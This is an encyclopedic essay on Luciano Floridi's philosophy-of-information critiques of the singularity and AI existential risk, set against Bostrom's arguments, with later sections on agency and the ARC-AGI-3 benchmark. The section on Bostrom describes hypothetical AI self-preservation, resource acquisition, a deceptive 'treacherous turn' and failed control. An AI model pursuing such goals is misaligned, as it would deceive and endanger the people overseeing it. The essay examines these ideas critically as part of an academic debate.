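# Philosophy-of-information critiques of the singularity and of AI existential risk

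## The critics, their opponents and the claims in dispute

The philosophy of information studies the nature of information and uses the concept to address older philosophical questions. Luciano Floridi developed the field more than anyone else, first at Oxford and later at Bologna and Yale. For example, logicians have long puzzled over how a valid argument can teach anyone anything when its premises already contain its conclusion. In 2009, Floridi and Marcello D'Agostino treated this as a question about how much information propositional logic carries.

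Most of Floridi's writing on computers is about how information-processing machines change people's picture of themselves. He calls this change a fourth revolution. Copernicus moved humanity from the centre of the universe, Darwin from the centre of the biological kingdom and Freud from the centre of rationality. In Floridi's account, Turing moved it from the centre of the "infosphere", the world of information processing. Machines now do many things better than people can, and Floridi holds that they do them without any intelligence. Since 2015 he has used this view to argue against those who fear that machines will one day far outthink humanity and perhaps end it. They call this danger existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

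Floridi often writes with others, but he is the sole author of the texts that broadly attack believers in superintelligence. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), which he wrote with J. W. Sanders, gives a definition of agency that does not require a mind. He evaluated the 2008 Loebner contest, a competition for programs that try to pass as human, with Mariarosaria Taddeo and Matteo Turilli. *GPT‐3* (2021), which he wrote with Massimo Chiriatti of IBM Italia, dismisses as "uninformed science fiction" the idea that this early language model was the beginning of a general artificial intelligence. Joint work on other subjects is no evidence that Sanders or Taddeo shares Floridi's view of believers in superintelligence.

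### Good's argument and the case for existential risk

The argument that Floridi attacks goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones, and the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Floridi quotes the whole passage in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (2022). Later writers mostly call Good's machine "superintelligence"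 and the explosion the "singularity".

Good's reasoning starts from a definition, so it gives no ground for thinking that anyone can build the first machine. "Unquestionably" also covers an assumption, namely that each round of redesign gains enough to make the next round pay. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, brought that assumption into the open in *Superintelligence* (2014). As Miles Brundage explains in a review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), Bostrom treats the growth of a system's intelligence as a fraction:

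rate of growth = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard further improvement is. At first, people supply the effort. Past a "crossover point" the system mostly improves itself, so the effort rises with its intelligence. If effort is proportional to intelligence, growth is exponential when recalcitrance stays constant, but linear when recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence. Whether there is an explosion therefore depends on how quickly improvement gets harder, which does not follow from any definition of ultraintelligence.

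Bostrom's case for concern has four steps: machines may surpass us, their goals may differ from ours, gaining power helps achieve most goals, and control may fail. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, brought the concern to a wide readership again in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about machines that pursue objectives their makers specified badly.

Bostrom's claim that machines may surpass us is about the coming decades, not the programs of 2014. Drawing on surveys of experts, he thought that human-level machine intelligence had a "fairly sizeable chance of being developed by mid-century", and some chance of arriving much sooner or much later. Digital systems also have advantages over brains, since engineers can copy them, edit them and give them more memory and processing power. Micaela Simeone, who compares the two philosophers' rhetoric in *Unknown Future, Repeated Present*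 (2022), reads Bostrom as holding that superintelligence deserves a strategy if it is logically possible at all. But his statement about mid-century is a stronger claim, because it estimates a likelihood that evidence can count for or against.

The worry about goals rests on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Brundage gives the example of an agent as intelligent as Einstein whose one aim is to count the blades of grass in a yard. Such a person would be bizarre, but the description is not contradictory, and the makers of a machine can combine abilities and aims that never occur together in people. The thesis depends on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding effective means to a goal, whatever the goal and whether or not the agent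 understands anything. The grass-counter would not qualify as intelligent if intelligence had to include wisdom or good values, but Bostrom's argument does not require intelligence in that sense.

The argument that an odd goal can make a machine dangerous also depends on the instrumental convergence thesis, which is that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same sub-goals useful. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, better technology and acquiring resources. All five would be useful to the grass-counter. It cannot count if someone switches it off, and it may count more accurately with more sensors and computers. It would come into conflict with people because they need the same resources or could turn it off, even if it neither hated them nor wanted to dominate them.

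Finally, control may fail because a very capable system would by default do what people asked for, not what they wished they had asked for. Brundage repeats an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, that a machine told to keep humans "safe and happy" might entomb them all in concrete coffins on heroin drips. Bostrom examines the obvious remedies, such as an "oracle" that only answers questions, and finds most of them more dangerous than they look. He also describes a "treacherous turn", in which, as Simeone summarises it, a system that cooperated while weak strikes without warning once it is strong. If that can happen, good behaviour in early tests is weak evidence of good behaviour later. Bostrom does not treat catastrophe as certain, but he calls steering AI towards safe outcomes the "essential task of our age".

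Readers who took the book seriously still disputed parts of it, especially its claims about speed. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence means being good at many separate mental tasks, with no single way to improve them all, so one project could hardly get far ahead of the rest of the world. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between the money spent on a technology and its later rate of progress. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, suggested in 2015 that AI might hit a wall of growing complexity, as human intelligence may too. All three objections concern the intelligence explosion and don't affect the claims about goals and power. A machine that took thirty years to reach great ability would have the same reasons to acquire resources as one that took a week, though people would have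 far longer to notice.

### Singularitarians and AItheists

Floridi's name for the people who believe all this is Singularitarians, members of a "Church" with three dogmas. He first listed them in an article of spring 2015 for a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association (APA), *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*:

1. Some form of artificial superintelligence is likely to appear in the foreseeable future.
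2. Humanity runs a major risk of being dominated by it.
3. People alive today have a leading duty to prevent the singularity or, failing that, to make sure that it turns out benign and of benefit to humanity.

In the 2022 version, Floridi changed the first dogma to read that ultraintelligence is "likely or at least not impossible". Someone who puts the chance of superintelligence this century at five per cent is not a Singularitarian under the 2015 wording, but may well be one under the later wording. The same goes for nearly everyone else who has not ruled out superintelligence, including Floridi, who grants that true AI is logically possible. Believers therefore have to be distinguished from everyone else by the other two dogmas.

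The dogmas fairly summarize the conclusions of Bostrom's case but leave out most of its reasons. "Humanity runs a major risk of being dominated" is roughly the conclusion of his claims about goals, power and control, but neither the 2015 article nor the 2022 one discusses orthogonality or instrumental convergence. The believers Floridi quotes are Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk, in remarks to journalists and on social media. The 2022 article mentions Bostrom and Russell only in a footnote, which refers readers to a critical review. Floridi depicts the feared machine as the Terminator, which enslaves humanity and pursues its own ends. Bostrom also dislikes this image, and complains in his book that "those inane Terminator pictures are taking a toll".

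Floridi agrees with some believers in the singularity that if an ultraintelligence were to appear, "then we would be in deep trouble", but he adds that the same holds for the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. He thinks true AI is "utterly implausible", because nobody has any idea how to begin engineering it, and that worrying about it draws attention away from real evils. A defender of Bostrom could answer that the worry was never about true AI in Floridi's sense, a conscious and comprehending machine like those in films, and that great instrumental intelligence would be enough. Much of the disagreement depends on whether that answer works.

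Floridi makes a parallel charge against the opposite party, whom he calls AItheists. They believe that computers can never think and that AI therefore raises no serious problem. On his account, they reason that AI is just computers, and that computers are just Turing machines (Turing's abstract model of what any computer can compute). Turing machines, they argue, are merely syntactic engines, which handle symbols by their form alone and not by their meaning, and such engines cannot think, know or be conscious. They conclude that there is no genuine AI, and so there can be no problems caused by it.

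He accepts a good deal of this. He says that computers have no understanding, and he writes that he agrees with much of the AItheism of John Searle, the philosopher best known for arguing that running a program is not enough for understanding. But he rejects the last inference. He argues that machines that understand nothing have already changed work, friendship, war, science and the law, and that these changes are large enough to need philosophical attention. He also objects to the word "cannot", because computers keep doing things they supposedly cannot do.

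In 2014 Searle reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* together with Floridi's *The Fourth Revolution* and, by Floridi's account, criticised Floridi as a believer in true AI. Floridi calls this nonsense. But his own description of the AItheist has a similar weakness, because he names Searle and lists several books on what computers cannot do but quotes nobody who concludes that AI raises no problems. Probably few people hold AItheism in that complete form. The description is most useful for marking out the position Floridi wants for himself, in what he calls the "boring middle".

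### Floridi's texts, and the systems they discuss

The criticism has changed less over the years than the machines have. These are the main statements of it, in order:

- Spring 2015: the APA newsletter article describes both churches and offers a bet, a plate of aubergine (which Floridi hates) against any program's winning the Loebner Prize gold medal by passing the Turing test before 16 July 2018.
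- January 2016: in the Financial Times, Floridi (2016), in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, tells a general readership that Musk is mistaken and that machines succeed because people make the world friendlier to them.
- May 2016: the Aeon essay *Should we be afraid of AI?* restates the argument at length, and in it Floridi (2016) also asks for AI that is friendly to the environment and treats people as ends.
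- November 2020: Floridi and Chiriatti try out GPT-3, the language model that the company OpenAI had released that year, with mathematical, semantic and ethical questions.
- 2022: *Ultraintelligent Machines* reworks the earlier essays, with the wider first dogma and with the pandemic and climate change as examples of real threats.
- March 2023: an editorial on ChatGPT, *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, makes the case that language models act successfully while understanding nothing.
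- August 2023: the book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* builds an ethics on the thesis that AI is an unprecedented divorce between agency and intelligence.
- After ChatGPT: asked in an interview whether generative AI had changed his view of the Singularitarians, Floridi answered that the problem had become worse, because people take each new success as a sign that the singularity is coming and because many of those now spreading the alarm make money from AI.

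From 2020 on, most of these texts concern language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters (175 billion in GPT-3). It takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece, which is a word or part of one. In training, a computer runs the network on passages that people have written and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the piece that actually came next more probable, repeating this an enormous number of times. To write, the system picks a piece according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

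GPT-3 was mostly the product of training to predict the next word. For ChatGPT, OpenAI added reinforcement learning, in which the network produces answers, people's judgements of such answers supply a score, and training shifts the parameters towards answers that score well. Floridi credits this addition with ChatGPT's large improvement over GPT-3. Developers have since used reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and tasks with software tools, where a computer can often check whether an attempt succeeded. Calling these systems next-word predictors accurately describes how they write and how their training begins, but it omits the later training, which rewards them for completing tasks.

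## Agency without intelligence

A system trained with rewards for completing tasks does more than continue a text. Floridi calls such a system an agent, and he thinks this word describes what engineers have achieved far better than "intelligence" does. His Latin phrase for this is *agere sine intelligere*, acting without understanding. The claim rests on the definition of agency that he and Sanders gave in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004).

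### Levels of abstraction and the three criteria

Floridi and Sanders hold that nobody can say whether a thing is an agent without first specifying which of its features they are considering. They call a choice of features a level of abstraction. In *Artificial agents and their moral nature* (2014), a chapter that reworks the earlier paper, Floridi illustrates this with three people discussing an object they never name. Anne, who might buy it, mentions its anti-theft device and single owner. Ben, who tinkers in his spare time, mentions that the engine is not the original one. Carole, an economist, mentions its stable market value and expensive spare parts. They are probably all describing a car, each at a different level of abstraction.

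An observable is a variable that holds one kind of data, together with a statement of the feature it stands for. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. Levels belong to people's descriptions of things, not to the things themselves, so Floridi and Sanders (2004) call their position "epistemological" in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*. They think some levels are better than others. Floridi holds that people can rank levels by how informative they are, how much they explain and how well they fit the data. Someone who wants to know whether the engine will last, for example, should prefer Ben's level to Anne's.

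To find the right level for agency, Floridi starts with a human being called Jan. Suppose a description records only that Jan produces some effect on the surroundings. At that level Jan is no different from an earthquake, and since an earthquake can hardly count as an agent, the description must leave out too much. Floridi therefore adds three criteria:

- Interactivity: the system and its environment can act on each other.
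- Autonomy: the system can change its state without a stimulus from outside.
- Adaptability: the system's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

In symbols, a system follows some rule of the form

next state = rule(current state, input)

An interactive system takes input and gives output. An autonomous one changes state even without input. An adaptable one changes the rule it follows in response to its inputs.

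Floridi's main example is Menace, a machine for learning noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961 and built from matchboxes. It has one matchbox for each of the roughly 300 positions in which it may have to move, and coloured beads in each box stand for the legal moves. The operator finds the box for the current position and picks a bead at random to decide Menace's move. If Menace loses the game, the operator removes the beads for the moves it made. After a draw the operator doubles those beads, and after a win makes four of each. Eventually the operator can no longer pick a bead that stands for a losing move.

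Is Menace an agent? Someone who watches a single game sees it respond to moves and choose unpredictably, so it is interactive and autonomous, but one game gives no sign of learning. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve, so it is adaptable as well, and therefore an agent. But someone who can also see inside the boxes finds that the rule never changed at all. The manual stays the same throughout, and only the number of beads varies:

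(next move, new beads) = fixed rule(board, beads, result of the game)

The apparent change of rule was a change of state, so Floridi concludes that Menace is neither adaptable nor an agent at this level.

The table below applies the same reasoning to four more familiar machines. Floridi discusses the thermostat himself, and the other rows extend his rules to systems he does not work through.

| System | What the observer can see | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
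|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Room temperature, its own state, the heater | yes | no | no |
| Robotic lawnmower | One afternoon's mowing | yes | yes | no |
| Robotic lawnmower | A season's mowing, in which its routes improve | yes | yes | yes |
| Chatbot | A week of separate conversations | yes | barely | no |
| Chatbot | Its answers before and after more training | yes | barely | yes |
| Software agent of 2026 | Orders and finished work over several projects | yes | yes | yes |
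| Software agent of 2026 | The same, plus its notes, parameters and program | yes | yes | no |

A system easily meets the criterion of autonomy if the observer knows little about it. Floridi notes that a thermostat whose casing changed colour with the temperature would seem autonomous to someone who could see the colour but not the temperature. Likewise, a robotic lawnmower appears to return to its charger of its own accord if the observer can't see the battery reading.

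The chatbot is a borderline case because it does nothing between prompts. While it answers, it changes state without new input from the user, and chance affects its choice of words, which was enough to make Menace autonomous. Its parameters stay fixed after training. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros 2024) compares the bare language model with the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. The model likewise keeps no trace of what it processes and has only the text so far to go on.

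Engineers build a software agent by adding to such a model. Barandiaran and Almendros list five kinds of addition: an external memory, methods that make the model plan, methods that make it check its own output, tools such as a web browser or a programming console, and exchanges with other agents. An agent given a faulty program to repair may search the files, run a test, revise its plan and leave notes that alter how it handles the next job. This is adaptability to a user who sees only the instructions and the repaired programs, but to an engineer who can read the notes it is a change of state under fixed rules, as with the beads.

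This holds for any computer program, and for a brain if brains follow fixed physical laws and someone could record their whole state. Adaptability in Floridi's sense therefore depends partly on what the observer can't see, which he accepts. He argues that a level of abstraction that hides the code suits modern software because users can't access the code. With language models, the argument applies even to engineers who can see every parameter. Barandiaran and Almendros estimate that a person doing GPT-3's arithmetic by hand, forty hours a week, would need around 500 million years to produce one short summary of an essay.

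Floridi and Sanders, who were writing about ethics, intentionally left minds out of the three criteria. Floridi's chapter imagines two agents in a hospital, H and W, both of which respond to patients, make flexible decisions and learn from past treatments. H kills a patient and W cures her. One of the two is human, but the reader isn't told which. Floridi counts both as moral agents because both have caused moral good or evil. He treats praise and blame as a separate matter that requires something more. A machine can be accountable, in the sense that people may trace harm to it and modify or remove it, without being responsible as a person is. A definition that leaves out minds works well for assigning this kind of accountability, but it was never meant to show that machines lack minds.

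### The decoupling argument

That further claim came from a different argument, which Floridi has pressed since language models became widely used. He says that people have "decoupled" successful action from intelligence. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Very different processes can lead to the same outcome. A mowed lawn looks the same whether a person or a robot cut it, and clean plates do not show whether they have been through a sink or a dishwasher.
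2. The process inside an AI system involves no understanding.
3. So success at a task does not require intelligence.
4. People have never before made anything that acts successfully, and learns to act better, without intelligence. So AI is a new form of agency.

Floridi contrasts AI with a sea wave to explain why learning matters. A wave changes the beach, but it can make only that change and cannot learn to make a better one. ChatGPT can improve through reinforcement learning, which Floridi, following a remark by Vincent Wang, describes as machine learning's way of "solving agency". This training does not require the network to understand what its scores are for.

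In 2023 Floridi said that AI systems don't reason at all. He later wrote in *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, the abstract of a lecture for Ohio State University's Moritz College of Law, that they act effectively and solve problems "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning". The word "genuine" matters because many language models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the quality of the answers often depends on these chains. Floridi would need to say what distinguishes genuine reasoning from a written chain of steps that reliably leads to the right result.

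Different processes can have the same outcome, but the lawn is a favourable example because mowing is one narrow task and people have often arranged the garden to suit the machine. A wide range of outcomes is better evidence about the process than a single one. A pupil may have copied one correct answer, but a pupil who solves a hundred unfamiliar problems of many kinds must have some method that follows the structure of the subject, though it need not resemble anyone else's. Showing that a machine's process differs from a person's is therefore not enough to show that it involves no intelligence, and the comparison with a lawnmower helps less as the machine succeeds at a wider range of tasks.

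Floridi's argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that the machine understands nothing, which he defends mainly on the ground that computers work on the form of symbols and not on their meaning. Barandiaran and Almendros, who themselves think that enthusiasts exaggerate what language models are, reject this style of argument. They point out that a human being, at the level of single neurons, is also a collection of dumb probabilistic processes. A system's abilities depend on how its parts work together, so a true description of the parts as statistical does not settle whether the system understands. They also say that the phrase "agents without intelligence" exposes a failure to justify denying that these agents are intelligent. Floridi therefore needs an argument about the organised whole, although their objection does not show that language models understand anything.

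The step from "no understanding" to "no intelligence" is also valid only if intelligence includes understanding. In 2023 Floridi lists being intelligent, understanding, reflecting, considering and grasping as things that successful action no longer needs, but he does not say how they are related. If intelligence is instrumental, as in Bostrom's argument, then a machine that regularly finds effective means to its goals is intelligent however it works internally, and the conclusion that it has no intelligence is false by definition.

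Menace makes it hard to claim that agency without intelligence is new. Its operator adds beads after a win and removes them after a loss, which is reinforcement learning with matchboxes. In 1961 it already played successfully and improved without understanding anything. The immune system also learns to fight particular infections without understanding them. The novelty of ChatGPT must then lie in its breadth, or in people having made something that broad. Floridi partly says so himself when he writes that earlier cultures knew this kind of agency but took it to be natural or supernatural, the work of animals, gods or spirits. This is quite a defensible claim about the history of culture, but it is weaker than his statement in the same passage that nobody had ever seen such agency before.

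### The missing definition of intelligence

Floridi defines agency with some care, but in his writings from 2020 to 2023 he gives no exact definition of intelligence. Some critics say that effective data processing simply is thinking. He replies that they have changed the meaning of the word, and that the dispute is therefore only verbal.

The reply is fair against someone who sees a computer win at chess and infers that it has a mind like a person's. But it also counts against Floridi. If calling effective processing intelligent is only a choice of words, so is refusing to call it intelligent. A computer scientist could accept every fact in Floridi's account and call what it describes "intelligence without understanding" instead of "agency without intelligence", and so far there is no reason to prefer either label.

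Floridi's denial that AI systems are intelligent is only a choice of words unless he names something that depends on intelligence and that these systems therefore lack. His 2023 editorial offers robustness as a candidate. He writes that language models are fragile because when they fail they fail suddenly and completely, and he presents one costly public error by Google's chatbot as the result of acting with "zero intelligence". Evidence can count for or against this version of the claim, and machines that failed less often, or less absurdly, would weaken it. If he instead reserved "intelligence" for an inner grasp of meaning that might make no difference to behaviour, no test result could count for or against the claim, but it would also imply nothing about how capable such machines may become.

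Floridi's own method makes the problem harder. In the 2014 chapter he says that no single definition of intelligence is adequate in every context, and he praises Alan Turing for choosing a level of abstraction (a typed conversation) before asking what would count as intelligent. Yet Floridi names no level when he calls AI "intelligence-free", and the two halves of "agency without intelligence" seem to need different ones. A language model counts as an agent only while the description leaves out its program and parameters, because its adaptability disappears once they are included. But to show that the model has no intelligence, Floridi looks inside it and finds statistical operations on form. He says in the chapter that two analyses are fairly comparable if they share a level, and these do not. Nothing in the external description rules out intelligence, and the internal description removes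 agency as well, just as it would for a person described neuron by neuron.

Floridi could answer that different purposes call for different levels of abstraction. A regulator needs to know what a system does to people and can ignore its parameters, but a scientist explaining the system cannot. This sensible answer fits the Ohio lecture, where he suggests asking what kind of agents these systems are instead of whether they "really" think. It makes the decoupling thesis a rather good recommendation about how lawyers and designers should describe AI, but it cannot show that engineers have discovered agency without intelligence.

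### Rival accounts of artificial agency

Other philosophers doubt the first half of the slogan, that AI systems are agents. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, tests the three criteria for agency on an octopus's tentacle. Three-fifths of the animal's nervous system lies in its tentacles, and a severed tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. When octopuses fetched food in experiments, the tentacle's own nerves, not the brain, determined where it bent. A tentacle meets all three criteria because it responds to what it touches, moves without instructions from the brain and stores patterns of movement that it has probably learned. But nobody thinks that each tentacle is a separate agent.

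The tentacle lacks what Figà-Talamanca calls functional unity, the ability both to generate goals and to pursue them. An observer can call its movement "fetching" only because the food ends up at the octopus's mouth. Without the octopus, the same movement might be just twitching. He says the same of a self-driving car, which is driving somewhere only because a person chose the destination. He prefers to call AI systems "scaffolds", parts of the environment that people use to think and act. AI systems are unusually responsive scaffolds, and their share in an action is hard to separate from the user's.

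The tentacle is not much of a problem for Floridi and Sanders, because Floridi's chapter already accepts companies as agents at a suitable level of abstraction, and even a paint whose electrical properties change when vibrations threaten to crack the structure beneath it. This makes the concept of agency very wide, and Figà-Talamanca replies that a word stretched so far, and qualified for every new case, no longer tells anyone much. That seems right about the paint. His point about interpretation is less convincing for newer software agents, because someone who knew nothing about the user could still recognise that one was looking for the fault in a program and testing a repair. Such an agent's overall goal, however, clearly comes from somewhere else, as the tentacle's does.

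In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), Maud van Lier disputes both halves of the slogan "agency without intelligence". She argues that language models do not produce meaningful texts alone, because a person has to write a suitable prompt, judge the answer and ask for corrections, as Floridi himself advises users to do. She concludes that the real agent is a "collaborative" one, made up of model and user, and that it is not intelligence-free because the user understands the text. She grants that the model's own part may involve no understanding.

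Given that concession, Floridi can reply that his claim was always about the machine's part. The person who presses the start button on a lawnmower is intelligent, but it does not follow that cutting the grass took intelligence. Her argument is strongest when people direct each step of the work, as most ChatGPT users did in early 2023, and weaker when a software agent takes a hundred steps from one instruction before anyone looks at the result. She limited her claim to the systems of the time and expected more independent ones to follow.

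Van Lier also complains that Floridi and Sanders call anything that affects its environment an agent, earthquakes included. But she mistakes their starting point, a description of Jan, for their definition, which adds three criteria meant to exclude earthquakes. Her wider worry still holds, because their concept does not distinguish an autonomous system from a merely automated one. She prefers to describe an agent as something that matters can be "up to", an idea she takes from the philosopher Helen Steward. Such an agent behaves in stable patterns that come from its nature, history and surroundings, but it can always depart from them. She leaves open whether a language model qualifies, and lists what would bear on the question, such as whether the model can decline to respond or settle anything without a prompt. Randomness in its choice of words makes the model unpredictable, but randomness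 alone hardly makes the choice up to the model.

Barandiaran and Almendros set the most demanding standard. They start from living things, and their model agent is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. On their account an agent must meet three conditions:

- Individuality: it produces and maintains itself as something distinct from its surroundings.
- Normativity: its own need to survive makes some things good for it and others bad.
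- Interactional asymmetry: it is the source of its dealings with the environment, and regulates them by those norms.

The bacterium builds its own membrane, which makes sugar good for it and poison bad, and it swims towards one and away from the other. ChatGPT fails the test of individuality because people build and maintain it, and its own activity does nothing to keep it in existence. It fails on normativity because its standards come from training scores that others chose. It partly fails on asymmetry because it acts only when prompted, though Barandiaran and Almendros allow that planning, memory and tools make a system somewhat more the source of its own actions. ChatGPT's output has the structure of purposeful behaviour, which it takes from the human texts in its training, but on their view it has no purpose of its own.

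Some writers reverse Floridi's phrase and suggest that language models are better described as "(collective) intelligence without agency". On this view, the intelligence belongs to the millions of people whose writing was used in training, and the model is something like a library that users can converse with. Unlike Floridi's version, this description explains where the competence comes from. It fits less well when automated checks, rather than people, have rewarded a model during training for solving problems by methods found in no human text.

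The two slogans contradict each other less than they seem to, because Floridi requires far less of an agent than Barandiaran and Almendros do. They concede that if an autonomous agent is just an automatic system that carries out a series of tasks efficiently, then language models with suitable additions may already qualify. Their stricter conditions concern where a system's goals come from and whether it sustains itself, not how well it pursues a goal that someone has given it. The machine whose only goal is to count blades of grass would also fail these conditions, because its makers gave it that goal, even though it could be extremely good at counting.

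## Adapting environments to machines

Floridi argues that AI systems succeed without intelligence because people have been rebuilding the world to suit them, a process he calls enveloping. In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space within which a robot can work. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, Floridi (2011) argued that drones and driverless vehicles were having less trouble getting around because their surroundings had become more suitable, while the machines themselves remained limited. He thought much speculation about the singularity came from mistaking engineers' great skill at reproducing the results of intelligent behaviour for progress in building intelligence, where he saw none.

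### Dishwashers, shoelaces and chess

In *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* (2019), Floridi explains that engineers automated dishwashing by putting a waterproof box around a machine with a few simple abilities, not by building an android to stand at the sink. Amazon's robotic shelves also work because the whole warehouse suits them. Floridi finds a driverless shuttle plausible at an airport, where someone controls the surroundings. He thinks it most unlikely that anyone will do this for his village's school bus, whose driver has to cope with snow, country roads and no satellite coverage.

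He explains what enveloping achieves by distinguishing a task's complexity from its difficulty. Complexity is the number of computing steps and the amount of memory a task takes, and difficulty is the skill it takes. Turning on a light is simple and easy. Tying shoelaces is simple but difficult, because it takes few steps but a lot of skill. Washing a pile of dishes is complex but easy, and ironing shirts is both complex and difficult. Machines handle complexity very well and difficulty badly, so automating a difficult task means changing the surroundings until the task is merely complex, even if it then takes far more computation.

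Nike did this for shoelaces in 2016, when it launched a shoe that adjusts its own fit using a sensor, a motor and a system of cables. A team in Madrid built TEO, a 1.8-metre-tall robot that can iron a shirt once somebody has laid it on the board. Floridi strongly doubts that such androids are the future of ironing, and expects box-like machines that take in wrinkled clothes and return them ironed.

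The scale of difficulty is less solid than the scale of complexity. Computer scientists can measure complexity against a standard machine, but Floridi has to stipulate a scale of difficulty, which he borrows from the study of human movement. He also lists washing the dishes among the tasks that need fine motor skills, shortly before he rates it as easy. It is easy for a person, and for a machine that encloses the dishes, but hardly for a robot at a sink. Difficulty therefore depends on who or what is doing the task and where. Unless someone can measure it independently, the claim that machines are bad at difficult tasks is close to circular.

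Floridi draws a more precise distinction between constitutive and constraining rules. The rules of chess are constitutive because they generate every legal move, and there is no chess without them. The rules of football are constraining. People were already kicking balls about, and the rules forbid some ways of doing it without determining what a player does next. In a Syndicate symposium on Floridi's 2023 book, the legal philosopher Massimo Durante adds that a cork can replace a lost chess piece because the piece only represents a set of rules, whereas footballers have bodies and intentions.

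A program that has the rules of chess can generate its own training data by playing against itself, because every game it plays is a genuine game of chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero played 44 million such games in nine hours and became the best player in the world without studying any human games. A standard chess encyclopaedia of 2018, which draws on the whole history of the game, has about 6.3 million games. Floridi generalises from this case that if people can turn an activity into a game, and then give that game constitutive rules, AI will be able to generate all its own training data and become the best "player" on the planet.

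Brain tumours don't meet this condition because nobody knows the exact rules by which they grow, so no program can simulate millions of realistic ones. Floridi grants that AI can still outperform experts by learning from real scans. He cites a system from DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital that matched or exceeded experts in deciding which eye patients to refer, after training on only 14,884 scans. His condition therefore identifies only the tasks AI can learn without human records, which are fewer than the tasks it can succeed at.

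### What the account predicts

If machines succeed because people have adapted the environment to them, they should perform worse where people haven't. Floridi illustrates this with a chess program in a building that catches fire. A human player hears the alarm and leaves, but the program, which can beat anybody at chess, keeps playing until the fire destroys it. The example fairly represents a chess program, whose only input is the position on the board. It is much weaker evidence about a system that accepts any text or image, since such a system could at least receive the alarm.

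Floridi has kept to the prediction. In his reply to Durante, he writes that AI systems do remarkably well in "artificially constituted domains while struggling in naturally constrained ones". But he also says that the more sophisticated a machine's capacities are, the less enveloping it needs. The prediction therefore applies to a machine of a given ability, and a more capable machine should be able to work further outside its envelope.

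Language models complicate Floridi's account. Grammar restricts what people say but does not generate conversations, so talking resembles football more than chess, and these models first learned it from human records. Their later training fits his account better. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which presents a benchmark of the same name, claims that today's reasoning models can automate any domain if the underlying model knows enough about it and the domain gives exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. This is close to Floridi's condition but less strict, since programming qualifies even though nobody has rules that generate every useful program.

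### Unfamiliar games

The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to test how well a system copes with something new. It consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can use at most five keys, an undo and a click on a cell, and gets no instructions. It has to discover what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. The designers avoided words, numbers and resemblances to existing games, and rejected levels that random play solved more than once in 10,000 attempts. They keep most of the games private. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified only if at least two finished it.

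The score depends on how many moves the player needs:

score for a level = (moves in the human baseline ÷ moves by the machine)²

A machine that takes 100 moves where the baseline is 10 would score 1%. Scores are capped slightly above the human level, and later levels count for more. Testers stop a run at five times the human number of moves, so any completed level earns roughly 4% or more. The best total when the benchmark came out was 0.5%, which means the machine failed most levels outright.

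| Model | What the model keeps between moves | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Its own replies | Semi-private | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Record of moves and brief notes | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Record of moves and brief notes | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Its reasoning, with older material condensed | Public | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Notes it chooses to keep | Semi-private | 62.7% |
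| GPT-6 Astra | Its reasoning, with older material condensed | Semi-private | 99.9% |

The public games are easier than the semi-private ones, so only scores on the same set are comparable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced the last two results in September 2026, about six months after the benchmark appeared. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that when Astra could keep its reasoning, it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

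The squared formula makes it hard to tell whether the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% reflects failed levels or extra moves. A player who finished every level with about a quarter more moves than the baseline would score roughly 63%, and so could one who played some levels perfectly and failed the rest.

### Harnesses and envelopes

Astra's two scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to its task. The harness gives the model each new position, carries out its moves and controls what it can still see of its earlier work. Because a harness surrounds a machine and can raise its score enormously, it might count as an envelope in Floridi's sense.

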